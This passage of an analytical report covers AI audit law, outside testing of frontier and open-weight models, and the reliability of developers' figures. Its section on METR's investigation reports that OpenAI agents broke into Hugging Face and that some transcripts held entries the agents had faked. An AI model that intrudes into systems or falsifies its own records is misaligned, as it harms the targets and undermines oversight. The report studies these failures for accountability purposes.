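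California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a reporting law. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes how much they used outside evaluators. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, so a company could comply with California's rule by disclosing that it had used no outside evaluator.

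Legislators elsewhere have proposed going further. A Massachusetts proposal would require developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan negotiated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which LawAI describes as a comprehensive frontier safety bill. It would require developers to obtain a form of third-party audit, and the director of CAISI would license and oversee the "independent verification organizations" involved, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

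Leading developers have also asked for outside checks, in milder forms. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted the law to require developers to have at least one "qualified independent evaluator" review their test results, with fines tied to global revenue. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework also includes third-party audits. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on the blueprint, objects that the blueprint's main requirements have "unstated prerequisites". Any audit law needs a detailed standard to audit against, and Brundage and colleagues found that no generally accepted one existed.

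The disagreement over who counts as a qualified evaluator became public in October, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part, which would have overridden some state laws.

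Licensing matters because without it a developer can largely decide who is qualified, and can replace a demanding evaluator with an easier one. A licensing body could also put a careless evaluator out of business. But a licence is only as reliable as the officials who grant it. A slow process could leave developers with nobody they were allowed to hire, and an administration could refuse licences to evaluators whose findings it disliked. Brundage and colleagues lean towards such control, though they would give much of it to a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. None of the federal proposals is law yet. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that congressional sources saw a chance of passage before 2027 only for a separate Senate bill, which was still in preparation.

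### METR's investigation of OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited outsiders to examine what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an unusually full account of the terms of that investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits.

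OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the records the investigators saw dated from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives that shorter period as the scope. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why. Six resembled questions METR had already published for such cases. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed.

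OpenAI also chose the first records. It supplied about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and added about 200 when the investigators asked for more. OpenAI had found them by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators therefore couldn't tell whether they had most of the relevant activity or only the part that matched OpenAI's search terms.

To check whether they had all the transcripts, the investigators used a separate copy, supplied by OpenAI, of messages the agents had left for one another on an internal system. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and matched a quarter. On the first two visits, the investigators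 had therefore relied on a minority of the evidence, roughly 30% by OpenAI's estimate.

OpenAI then used a simpler search to assemble a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, and invited the investigators back. The same check indicated that the agents in this set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any auditor could use this method, given two sets of records that the developer did not select in the same way. The check also changed the outcome here, since OpenAI released the fuller set after the investigators showed that the earlier one was inadequate.

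With nearly complete records, METR could establish which models were involved, reconstruct the order of events and answer most of its questions about the agents' reasoning. Other questions were out of scope, including whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's repairs would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had said in July that a thorough inquiry would require running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. By the end of the third visit, METR had interviewed nine researchers and received nearly all the relevant transcripts. It could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from accessing, and it did not mention training data among the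 records it received.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of the same model. It made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained small entries that the agents had faked. This is a problem for auditors, who depend on a company's logs being accurate.

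OpenAI provided the computing for all this free. It would otherwise have cost about $400,000. The auditing proposal allows that much for an entire AAL-1 audit, so its estimates may be too low for investigations of large incidents.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR could still describe the terms of the work, and it stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement lets readers know whether the cuts matter without revealing what was in them. The statement doesn't cover OpenAI's own report on the incident, which METR had not seen before publication and did not check.

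### Would auditors go easy on developers?

Some readers thought these terms ruled out independence. In comments on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that OpenAI could redact what it disliked and refuse to invite METR next time, while taking credit for allowing an investigation. Another replied that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data. A third thought the report was limited but much better than having only the company's account.

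The best evidence for the objection comes from METR. Wijk and colleagues admit that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. METR has also contradicted developers in public. For example, it found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So the pressure probably affects tone and emphasis more than findings, though outsiders can't measure what a report left out. The same worry applies to the IMF, whose ratings of countries' data have tended to be lenient.

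Financial interests create a more familiar conflict. The auditors of Enron and Wirecard approved accounts that concealed enormous problems before the companies collapsed, and Brundage and colleagues warn against auditors earning most of their income from a few large clients. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit, require a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, separate auditing from consulting, and never let payment depend on the result. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees, but with so few frontier developers, a specialist firm could hardly stay below that.

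The paper therefore favors arrangements in which developers don't pay their auditors directly. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The money could also come from a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or the businesses that use the models in high-stakes work. At AAL-3, someone other than the company under audit would have to pay. The paper doesn't choose among these methods because there is little evidence on how well any of them works, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026.

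None of this would have solved METR's problem at OpenAI, because METR took no fee but depended on the company for access. Standard contracts would help by setting in advance what an auditor may see and publish, and a regulator could assign auditors so that companies couldn't choose lenient ones. The LessWrong critic went further and wanted a law that forces companies to admit investigators after any sufficiently serious incident. OpenAI could then no longer respond to a harsh report by refusing the next visit, but the investigators would still need its staff to tell them which records exist.

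## The case for measuring models without developers' cooperation

Audits and pre-release tests need the developer's consent, so some people want governments to rely on evidence they can gather without permission. Anyone who can pay for an account can test a released model. A government can download an open-weight model and run it in its own laboratory. When people use a model to find flaws in software, public records of those flaws show some of what it can do.

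The best reason to measure models without developers' cooperation is that some developers would never sign an agreement with a Western government. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June 2026 and published no results on hacking, safeguards or how well the model resists hijacking by outsiders. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, covers all three.

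Anyone with suitable hardware can also download GLM-5.2 and repeat the tests, whereas the public has to trust the NSA's classified ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI ran its own tests and found that the model refused none of the hacking or biology tasks. CAISI found that the model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but never refused to build an exploit when the request looked like ordinary technical work. Readers can compare the two sets of tests and judge which is closer to the requests a criminal would make.

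### Testing through public access

Testing a model through an ordinary account takes a set of questions, some software and a budget. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs its own tests with Inspect, AISI's free software, and uses the same documented settings for every model. It adds results from official leaderboards and combines the scores into an index of general ability. Officials can use the index to compare models from different companies, even companies that would prefer not to be compared.

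Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that any two scores on the same benchmark are hard to compare because test set-ups differ. The software that gives a model its tools and instructions strongly affects agents' scores, especially those of weaker agents. The largest source of errors is the service that passes the tester's requests to the model, because such services have bugs and outages. The wording of instructions can also matter. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics problems when CAISI left out the prompt that Z.ai recommends.

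Filters are a worse problem when testing for dangerous abilities, which is why the model in the Larch example scored only 8 of 40 when the agency tested it through an ordinary account. Testing this way also exposes secret questions to the developer, because they pass through its computers. Public access therefore works best for coding, mathematics and science, where filters rarely interfere and governments have the least to fear.

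### Testing open-weight and foreign models

A government can test an open-weight model without an account and without revealing its questions to the developer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models, whose weights the developers keep private. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The easiest tasks would suit a data analyst with little security training, and only eight tasks are at the hardest level, which needs ten years' experience.

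AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI gave each model 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens. At advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so money is not much of an obstacle to this kind of testing.

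On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. On the simulated network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's main finding is that open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. But that range understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed. It was five months behind on the separate tasks but at least seven months behind on the network, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when it came out.

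CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 with different tests. It downloaded the weights, ran them on its own cloud servers and found that the model's hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6. To make sure it had set the model up properly, it reran two of Z.ai's published tests and got the same results. A government that doesn't rely on a developer's numbers may still find them useful for checking its own setup.

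CAISI has tested Chinese models since 2025, starting with DeepSeek's and continuing with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. To turn scores on many tests into one figure, it uses item response theory, a method designed for exams. Each model gets an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, and CAISI rescales them so that a 400-point lead means ten times better odds of solving a task. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means about 14 times better odds, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solved half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

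CAISI then looked for the first American model to reach DeepSeek's level. It was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier, whereas the tests DeepSeek chose implied a lag of about two months. As an American agency, CAISI has an obvious interest in finding that Chinese models are behind, but it fixed its tests before seeing the results, and the British figures for GLM-5.2 largely agree with its own.

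UK AISI and CAISI can also assess a model before its weights are out, though with less certainty. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* appeared on the 23rd. The way the model was hosted limited the agencies to a few tests, and they based the model's overall hacking score on one benchmark, ExploitBench. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack in The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs.

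These tests probably underestimate what attackers could do. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' results, and CAISI did not remove the models' trained-in refusals, though anyone with the weights can do so.

The comparison also still depends partly on developers' cooperation. CAISI tested the leading closed models with their outer safeguards off, and ordinary customers can't get those versions. So American developers helped provide the models used for comparison, even though Z.ai did not help with the measurement. Without that help, filters would block some of the closed models' attempts, and the Chinese models would seem closer behind than they are.

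### When will everyone have it?

Governments care how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones because that lag is the time they have to prepare. Once an open-weight model can do what today's closed models do, nobody can withdraw it or monitor who uses it.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates an open model's lag in the usual way, as the time from the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as well to the open model's release. The result depends on the tests used, as the figures for GLM-5.2 show.

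| Who measured GLM-5.2 | Tests | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | A general index from the firm Artificial Analysis | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | 70 separate hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | 15 benchmarks in several fields | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

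Benchmark results also depend on whether the questions are public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on private tests but 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can train on public questions, so the private figure is probably the better guide to real ability.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. AISI estimated at the time that downloadable models lagged by 6 to 10 months, so if a British minister had asked when one would hack as well as Opus 4.5, officials would have answered between late May and late September 2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched it on the separate hacking tasks in April, about a month before the earliest date, and GLM-5.2 matched it on the simulated network in June, within the range. The forecast was decent, but a hospital that had planned to finish its security work in May would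 have been late.

The minister might now ask the same question about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking in September 2026. Based on AISI's newer lag of 4 to 7 months, the answer is January to April 2027, though this depends on several assumptions.

One assumption is that open-weight models will stay equally far behind the frontier. AISI found that the lag had shrunk for hacking, but on Epoch AI's general index it was four months, slightly longer than in October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). By October 2026 the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

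The calculation also assumes that GPT-6 Astra was an ordinary step forward. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the big jumps of April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. If GPT-6 Astra was seven months ahead of the trend and open-weight models only keep up their old pace, the calculation gives August to November 2027 instead.

Finally, some company has to keep publishing the weights of its best model, and people have to be able to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. That is far too many for a home computer, so "everyone" means everyone who can rent the hardware or pay a company to host the model. Because the estimated date varies so much, a government planning its defences should probably use the early one.

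### Inferring ability from its effects

Outsiders can study a model through its effects and whatever others have published about it, much as economists sometimes estimate GDP from satellite images of lights at night. Mythos Preview is the obvious case, because Anthropic never put it on general sale. In April 2026, the company's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating the model's danger.

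Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit for it. For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and drew a trend through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal, partly because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received.

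No public benchmark for finding flaws was hard enough, so Epoch counted real flaws instead. At 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded flaws rated high or critical was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This increase could reflect more searching as well as a better model, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. A company that searches ten times as hard will find more flaws even with last year's model. Epoch also cites the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software in which Mythos Preview found one minor flaw after other AI tools had already scanned it. Epoch concluded that the model was a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

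I find the result on exploits convincing, but it relies partly on developers' numbers. Epoch took many of OpenAI's scores from system cards, one set of Mythos Preview results from Anthropic, and others from AISI, which had access to the model. Epoch didn't need permission to write the review, but it would have little to review if developers stopped publishing scores and giving testers access.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has tried to measure what Project Glasswing achieved. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found. It first posts a digital fingerprint of each finding and publishes the details later, so outsiders can check that the details match the fingerprint. The date beside each fingerprint comes from Anthropic's records, and the fingerprint doesn't prove it.

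On 2 November, Anthropic counted 37,966 possible flaws, of which 7,349 were in the ledger. VulnCheck complains in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that only 217 of those were marked as fixed. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that another 4,866 had been sent to the software's maintainers but not marked as fixed. Most of the rest were duplicates or withdrawn.

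Anthropic's dashboard gives a better picture. It counts 629 flaws as patched because it includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report (Anthropic, 2026). Cornelißen (2026) explains the difference in *Glasswing* and adds that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software quietly, so those repairs never appear in the ledger.

The choice of count also changes the trend. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes in the ledger between early September and November and concluded that fixing had stalled. But the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in September, according to Garrity in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and 208 more by November. The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched also rose, from 6% (97 of 1,596) in May, when Openwall (2026) carried a copy of the dashboard's figures, to 12% (629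 of 5,087) in November. I think VulnCheck was wrong about the stall, though most reported flaws remain unfixed.

Neither count is a good measure of how capable the model is. Maintainers are often volunteers, and a flaw can go unfixed for months because nobody has time for it. Anthropic is short of people too. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

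The ledger is more informative about severity. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. The maintainers are responsible for the software, so their ratings are useful evidence against early claims of thousands of serious flaws. VulnCheck also searched public records for flaws credited to Anthropic and found 442, about twice as many as the ledger marked as fixed. Attackers had used two of them, which is only somewhat reassuring because the programme aimed to find flaws before attackers did.

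### Is late evidence any use?

All three methods need a model to be in use somewhere, so they rarely give a government any warning before release. They also miss models that companies keep to themselves, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Even a short delay can matter for open-weight models, since nobody can recall the weights once they are published. The joint report on Kimi K3 came out four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, but the one on GLM-5.2 came out three weeks after the model was available to download.

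Supporters reply that late figures from outsiders still discourage developers from inflating early ones, because a developer that expects its tests to be rerun within weeks has less to gain from doing so. Some evidence supports this. Epoch AI found that most of the scores developers reported on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, were close to its own. But GPQA is easy to rerun, and the developers might have been honest anyway. The threat of checking also didn't stop DeepSeek from choosing tests that made its model look six months more advanced than CAISI found it to be. Corrections also help only if people see them, and *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* notes that the scores outsiders publish after release are not the ones people cite most.

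I think the reply is right about ordinary benchmarks but much weaker on dangerous abilities. Epoch could find out if a developer exaggerated its model's mathematical ability by testing the model through an ordinary account. But if the developer understated how well a closed model could hack, an outsider would also get a low score, because the filters would block the test.

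## Do developers' incentives distort what they report?

The case for auditing is strongest if developers' numbers are roughly right, because auditors then only have to find the exceptions. If the numbers are biased in one direction, a government that checks a few and trusts the rest will misjudge most models, so it has more reason to take its own measurements.

Developers can have reason to overstate some scores and understate others. High scores in mathematics and coding sell models. But a developer may prefer a low score for a dangerous ability, because a high one can trigger the company's own safety rules or lead the US government to ask for the model before release. Even for dangerous abilities, some sceptics suspected the opposite in April 2026, when they thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger of Claude Mythos Preview. Because the distortion could go in either direction, an official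 can't correct for it by lowering every score by a few points.

### Scores that outsiders have checked

The best-known gap between a developer's score and an independent one concerns OpenAI's o3 model and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI wrote. When OpenAI unveiled o3 in December 2024, it announced a score of over 25%, while no other model got more than about 2%. After OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI's own test gave it about 10%, Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*.

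The 15-point gap is too big to be chance. The two tests probably used 180 and 290 problems, which would give the difference a standard error of about four points. Most of the gap seems to come from settings. OpenAI's chief research officer had said during the announcement that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a great deal of computing power on each question. The news site BusinessGhana described the figure as a likely upper bound, from a version that used more computing power than the one customers got. OpenAI had disclosed the settings, but anyone who remembered only the number would have expected a product more than twice as good at these problems as the one that went on sale.

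The gap was even wider for o3-mini, a smaller model. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that it scored over 32% on the first attempt in OpenAI's test, with a tool for running Python code, and 11% in Epoch AI's test, which used Epoch AI's own software. Better software could explain a higher total. It's less obvious why the model's score on the hardest problems in OpenAI's test, over 28%, was so close to its overall score. In Epoch AI's test, a version set to a lower reasoning level did much better on the easiest problems than on the rest.

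OpenAI had also commissioned 300 of the test's problems, owned them and could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI was holding back, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know this. The two organisations had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train models on the material. Epoch AI's low score for o3 is some evidence that OpenAI kept to it, since a model that had memorised the answers should have got far more than 10%.

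Meta's case looks worse. LMArena ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place, but Meta had customised that version to please human voters. LMArena complained that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). When LMArena ranked the version that people could download, it came 32nd, behind rivals released months earlier, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

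Meta's announcement, also on Willison's blog, did credit the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", but few readers would have guessed how much this version differed from the product. The Decoder reported that the special version fell only from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted its ranking for the length and formatting of answers, so long, neat answers explain little of the gap to 32nd place. Meta's score was accurate for the model it entered, so this was selective reporting, as was DeepSeek's choice of flattering tests.

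A more recent case involves a number that a developer might want to keep low. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It expressed more doubt in a private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the speed-up could plausibly have passed two overall. METR, which read the private version, calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

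The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers were unlikely to guess that the figure was so close to a doubling, the level Anthropic was watching for. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

These gaps come from generous settings, an unusual version of the model, a convenient choice of tests, and a missing caveat. None points to invented results or a simple scoring mistake. An official who asks about those four causes will catch many such gaps without rerunning any tests.

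Outside tests often agree with developers' figures. Epoch AI got close to most developers' reported scores on the science test GPQA, and CAISI matched Z.ai's results when it reran two of the company's tests. Journalists have little reason to write about a score that an outsider has confirmed, so the well-known gaps probably make developers look less reliable than they are. Those gaps still show how a number can mislead, but their average is not a good estimate of how far off a typical number is.

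### Figures that only a developer can produce

Epoch AI could test o3 because OpenAI sold it. No outsider can rerun August inside Anthropic.

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work that month (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it.

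A rater's mistakes can change such a figure a lot. Suppose Claude really led 15% of the work. Suppose also that the rating model recognises 90% of that work, but wrongly credits Claude with 15% of the work that people led. The reported share would then be

0.90 × 15% + 0.15 × 85% = 26%.

The February figure makes an error this large less likely. Claude led almost nothing then, so a rating model that wrongly attributed 15% of people's work to Claude should have produced a figure of at least 15%. The error could still have grown since February if the rating model changed, or if people and Claude now share tasks so closely that it's hard to tell who is leading.

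To check the 26%, an outsider would need Anthropic's definition of "led", the list of work it divided up, and how it weighted large projects against small ones. The outsider would then draw a random sample, read the records and have human experts rate each piece of work without seeing the model's rating. A sample of 400 would give a margin of error of about four percentage points. Running the same rating model on the February records would also help show whether the growth is real.

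Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They would monitor this figure and two others, one of which is how the company divides its computing power. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had planned to check the split between safety work and work on making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that part midway through METR's visit, before it had reached a conclusion.

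OpenAI's best-known internal figure is the share of research tasks its agents complete without human help. For tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks estimated at four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November.

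OpenAI explained how it measured success in an earlier post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, though the November method may differ. In the September post, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the classifier couldn't judge 20 of 100 tasks and found that 37 of the other 80 had succeeded, the reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. Tasks also counted as successes when humans had helped, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data had needed at least one intervention.

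The average success rate can also change when the mix of tasks changes, even if the agents don't. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of these checks but failed three-quarters of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. If agents did only these two kinds of work, in equal amounts, their average would be 52%. If researchers then raised the share of checks to 70%, the average would be 63%. OpenAI's researchers did give agents noticeably more monitoring of training runs between January and August.

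An outsider would therefore need a random sample of all the tasks, including the uncertain ones, and the agents' full records and output. Experienced researchers could then re-estimate the hours, judge the output and check whether anyone used it. Because people choose what to delegate, the outsider should also give the March and October agents the same fixed set of tasks.

Both companies have some reason to want high figures. OpenAI had publicly promised an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and announced in its September post that it had reached the goal according to its own measurements. But OpenAI also warned in that post that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its figures for code and experiments. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said one of its own numbers, an eightfold figure for code, almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, which a company intent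 on exaggerating would not have disclosed.

### What happens when governments report on themselves

Researchers have better evidence about governments because they can often independently measure what a government reports. In *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (2015), Justin Sandefur and Amanda Glassman compared African countries' official records of vaccination and schooling with household surveys. Clinics and schools produce the official counts and pass them through district offices to a ministry. Survey interviewers visit a random sample of homes, ask about each child and look at vaccination cards. Neither the family nor the interviewer earns anything from a particular answer.

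The vaccination comparison used a change in aid. In 2000, Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines in poor countries, began paying governments $20 for each additional child who received a third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. It relied on the governments' own figures to count the children. Gavi's scheme paid nothing for measles vaccinations, although the same clinics gave and recorded them. Sandefur and Glassman found that official figures increasingly exceeded survey estimates for the vaccine that earned money, but not for measles. If clinics had simply become worse at counting, the official figures for both vaccines should have diverged from the surveys.

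Stephen Lim and colleagues had already estimated the cost in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (2008). In 51 countries that received the payments, official figures implied 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, while surveys implied 7.4 million, give or take nearly two million. Gavi had paid about $290 million, but should have paid about $150 million by the survey count.

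Sandefur and Glassman found a similar pattern in schools. Kenya abolished primary-school fees in 2003 and gave schools a grant for each pupil instead. Official enrolment kept rising over the next few years, while surveys showed hardly any change. Across 21 African countries, enrolment rose about three percentage points more in official records than in surveys, which made the average increase look about a third larger than it was.

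The two cases differ in who misled whom. Gavi paid governments, so a government that inflated its vaccination figures gained at the donors' expense. Kenya's government paid schools, so a head teacher who listed absent children gained at the government's expense, and the ministry could publish a false figure in good faith. But a health ministry may also have believed inflated counts from its districts, and comparing totals can't show which official added the children.

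### Testing GDP growth from space

There is no equivalent of a vaccination card for checking GDP, so economists looked for something that moves with GDP and that no government reports. One such measure is light at night, because people use more light as they earn and produce more. From 1992, American military weather satellites provided a yearly digital record of how brightly each part of the world shone at night. Vernon Henderson, Adam Storeygard and David Weil found in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (2012) that when a country's lights grew 10% brighter, its GDP typically grew by about 3%.

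Official figures sometimes show less growth than satellite images of night lights suggest. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, official figures showed the economy shrinking by 2.6% a year from the early 1990s to the mid-2000s, but the lights suggested growth of about 2.4%. Few governments would invent a slump, so it is more likely that the statistical office, working in a country at war, missed much of what people were producing.

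Luis Martínez used the lights to look for deliberate exaggeration in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022). He covered more than 180 countries from 1992 to 2013 and asked whether the same increase in light went with more reported growth in less free countries. In simplified form, he estimated

reported GDP growth = (β + γ × autocracy) × growth in light,

where β is the usual relationship and γ measures how much it changes as a country becomes more autocratic. If autocracies and democracies reported equally honestly, and their economies used light in the same way, γ would be zero. Martínez found that it was positive, and large enough to imply that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. An autocracy whose economy really grew by 2% would report 2.7%.

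Martínez checked many reasons besides exaggeration why autocracies might report more GDP for each extra unit of light, such as greater oil exports, fewer homes with electricity, and the quality of statistical offices. None explained the result. The pattern of the exaggeration is more persuasive evidence. It is concentrated in parts of GDP for which statisticians depend on the government's own information, such as investment and public spending. It also appears only once countries have become too rich for cheap loans and grants from the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries. Until then, a government that overstated its growth risked losing that money.

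The 35% is an average, so it can't show that any one government lied in a particular year. If democracies exaggerate too, the method misses the exaggeration they share with autocracies.

For AI, this evidence supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that people exaggerate more when they are rewarded for a number nobody else can check, and that they may overstate or understate it. The size of the bias doesn't carry over to AI developers, because no one pays them $20 per benchmark point and customers can find out for themselves that a model is bad at mathematics. Internal figures such as the 26% are more like the vaccination counts, because outsiders have no equivalent of a household survey to check them against.

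### When a developer is wrong about itself

A developer can also mislead a government unintentionally, as the Kenyan ministry probably did. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR estimated that the company's progress had sped up only about twofold. Both can be true, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run. But an executive who honestly took the polls as a measure of the company's progress would be badly wrong. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it cited its own research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

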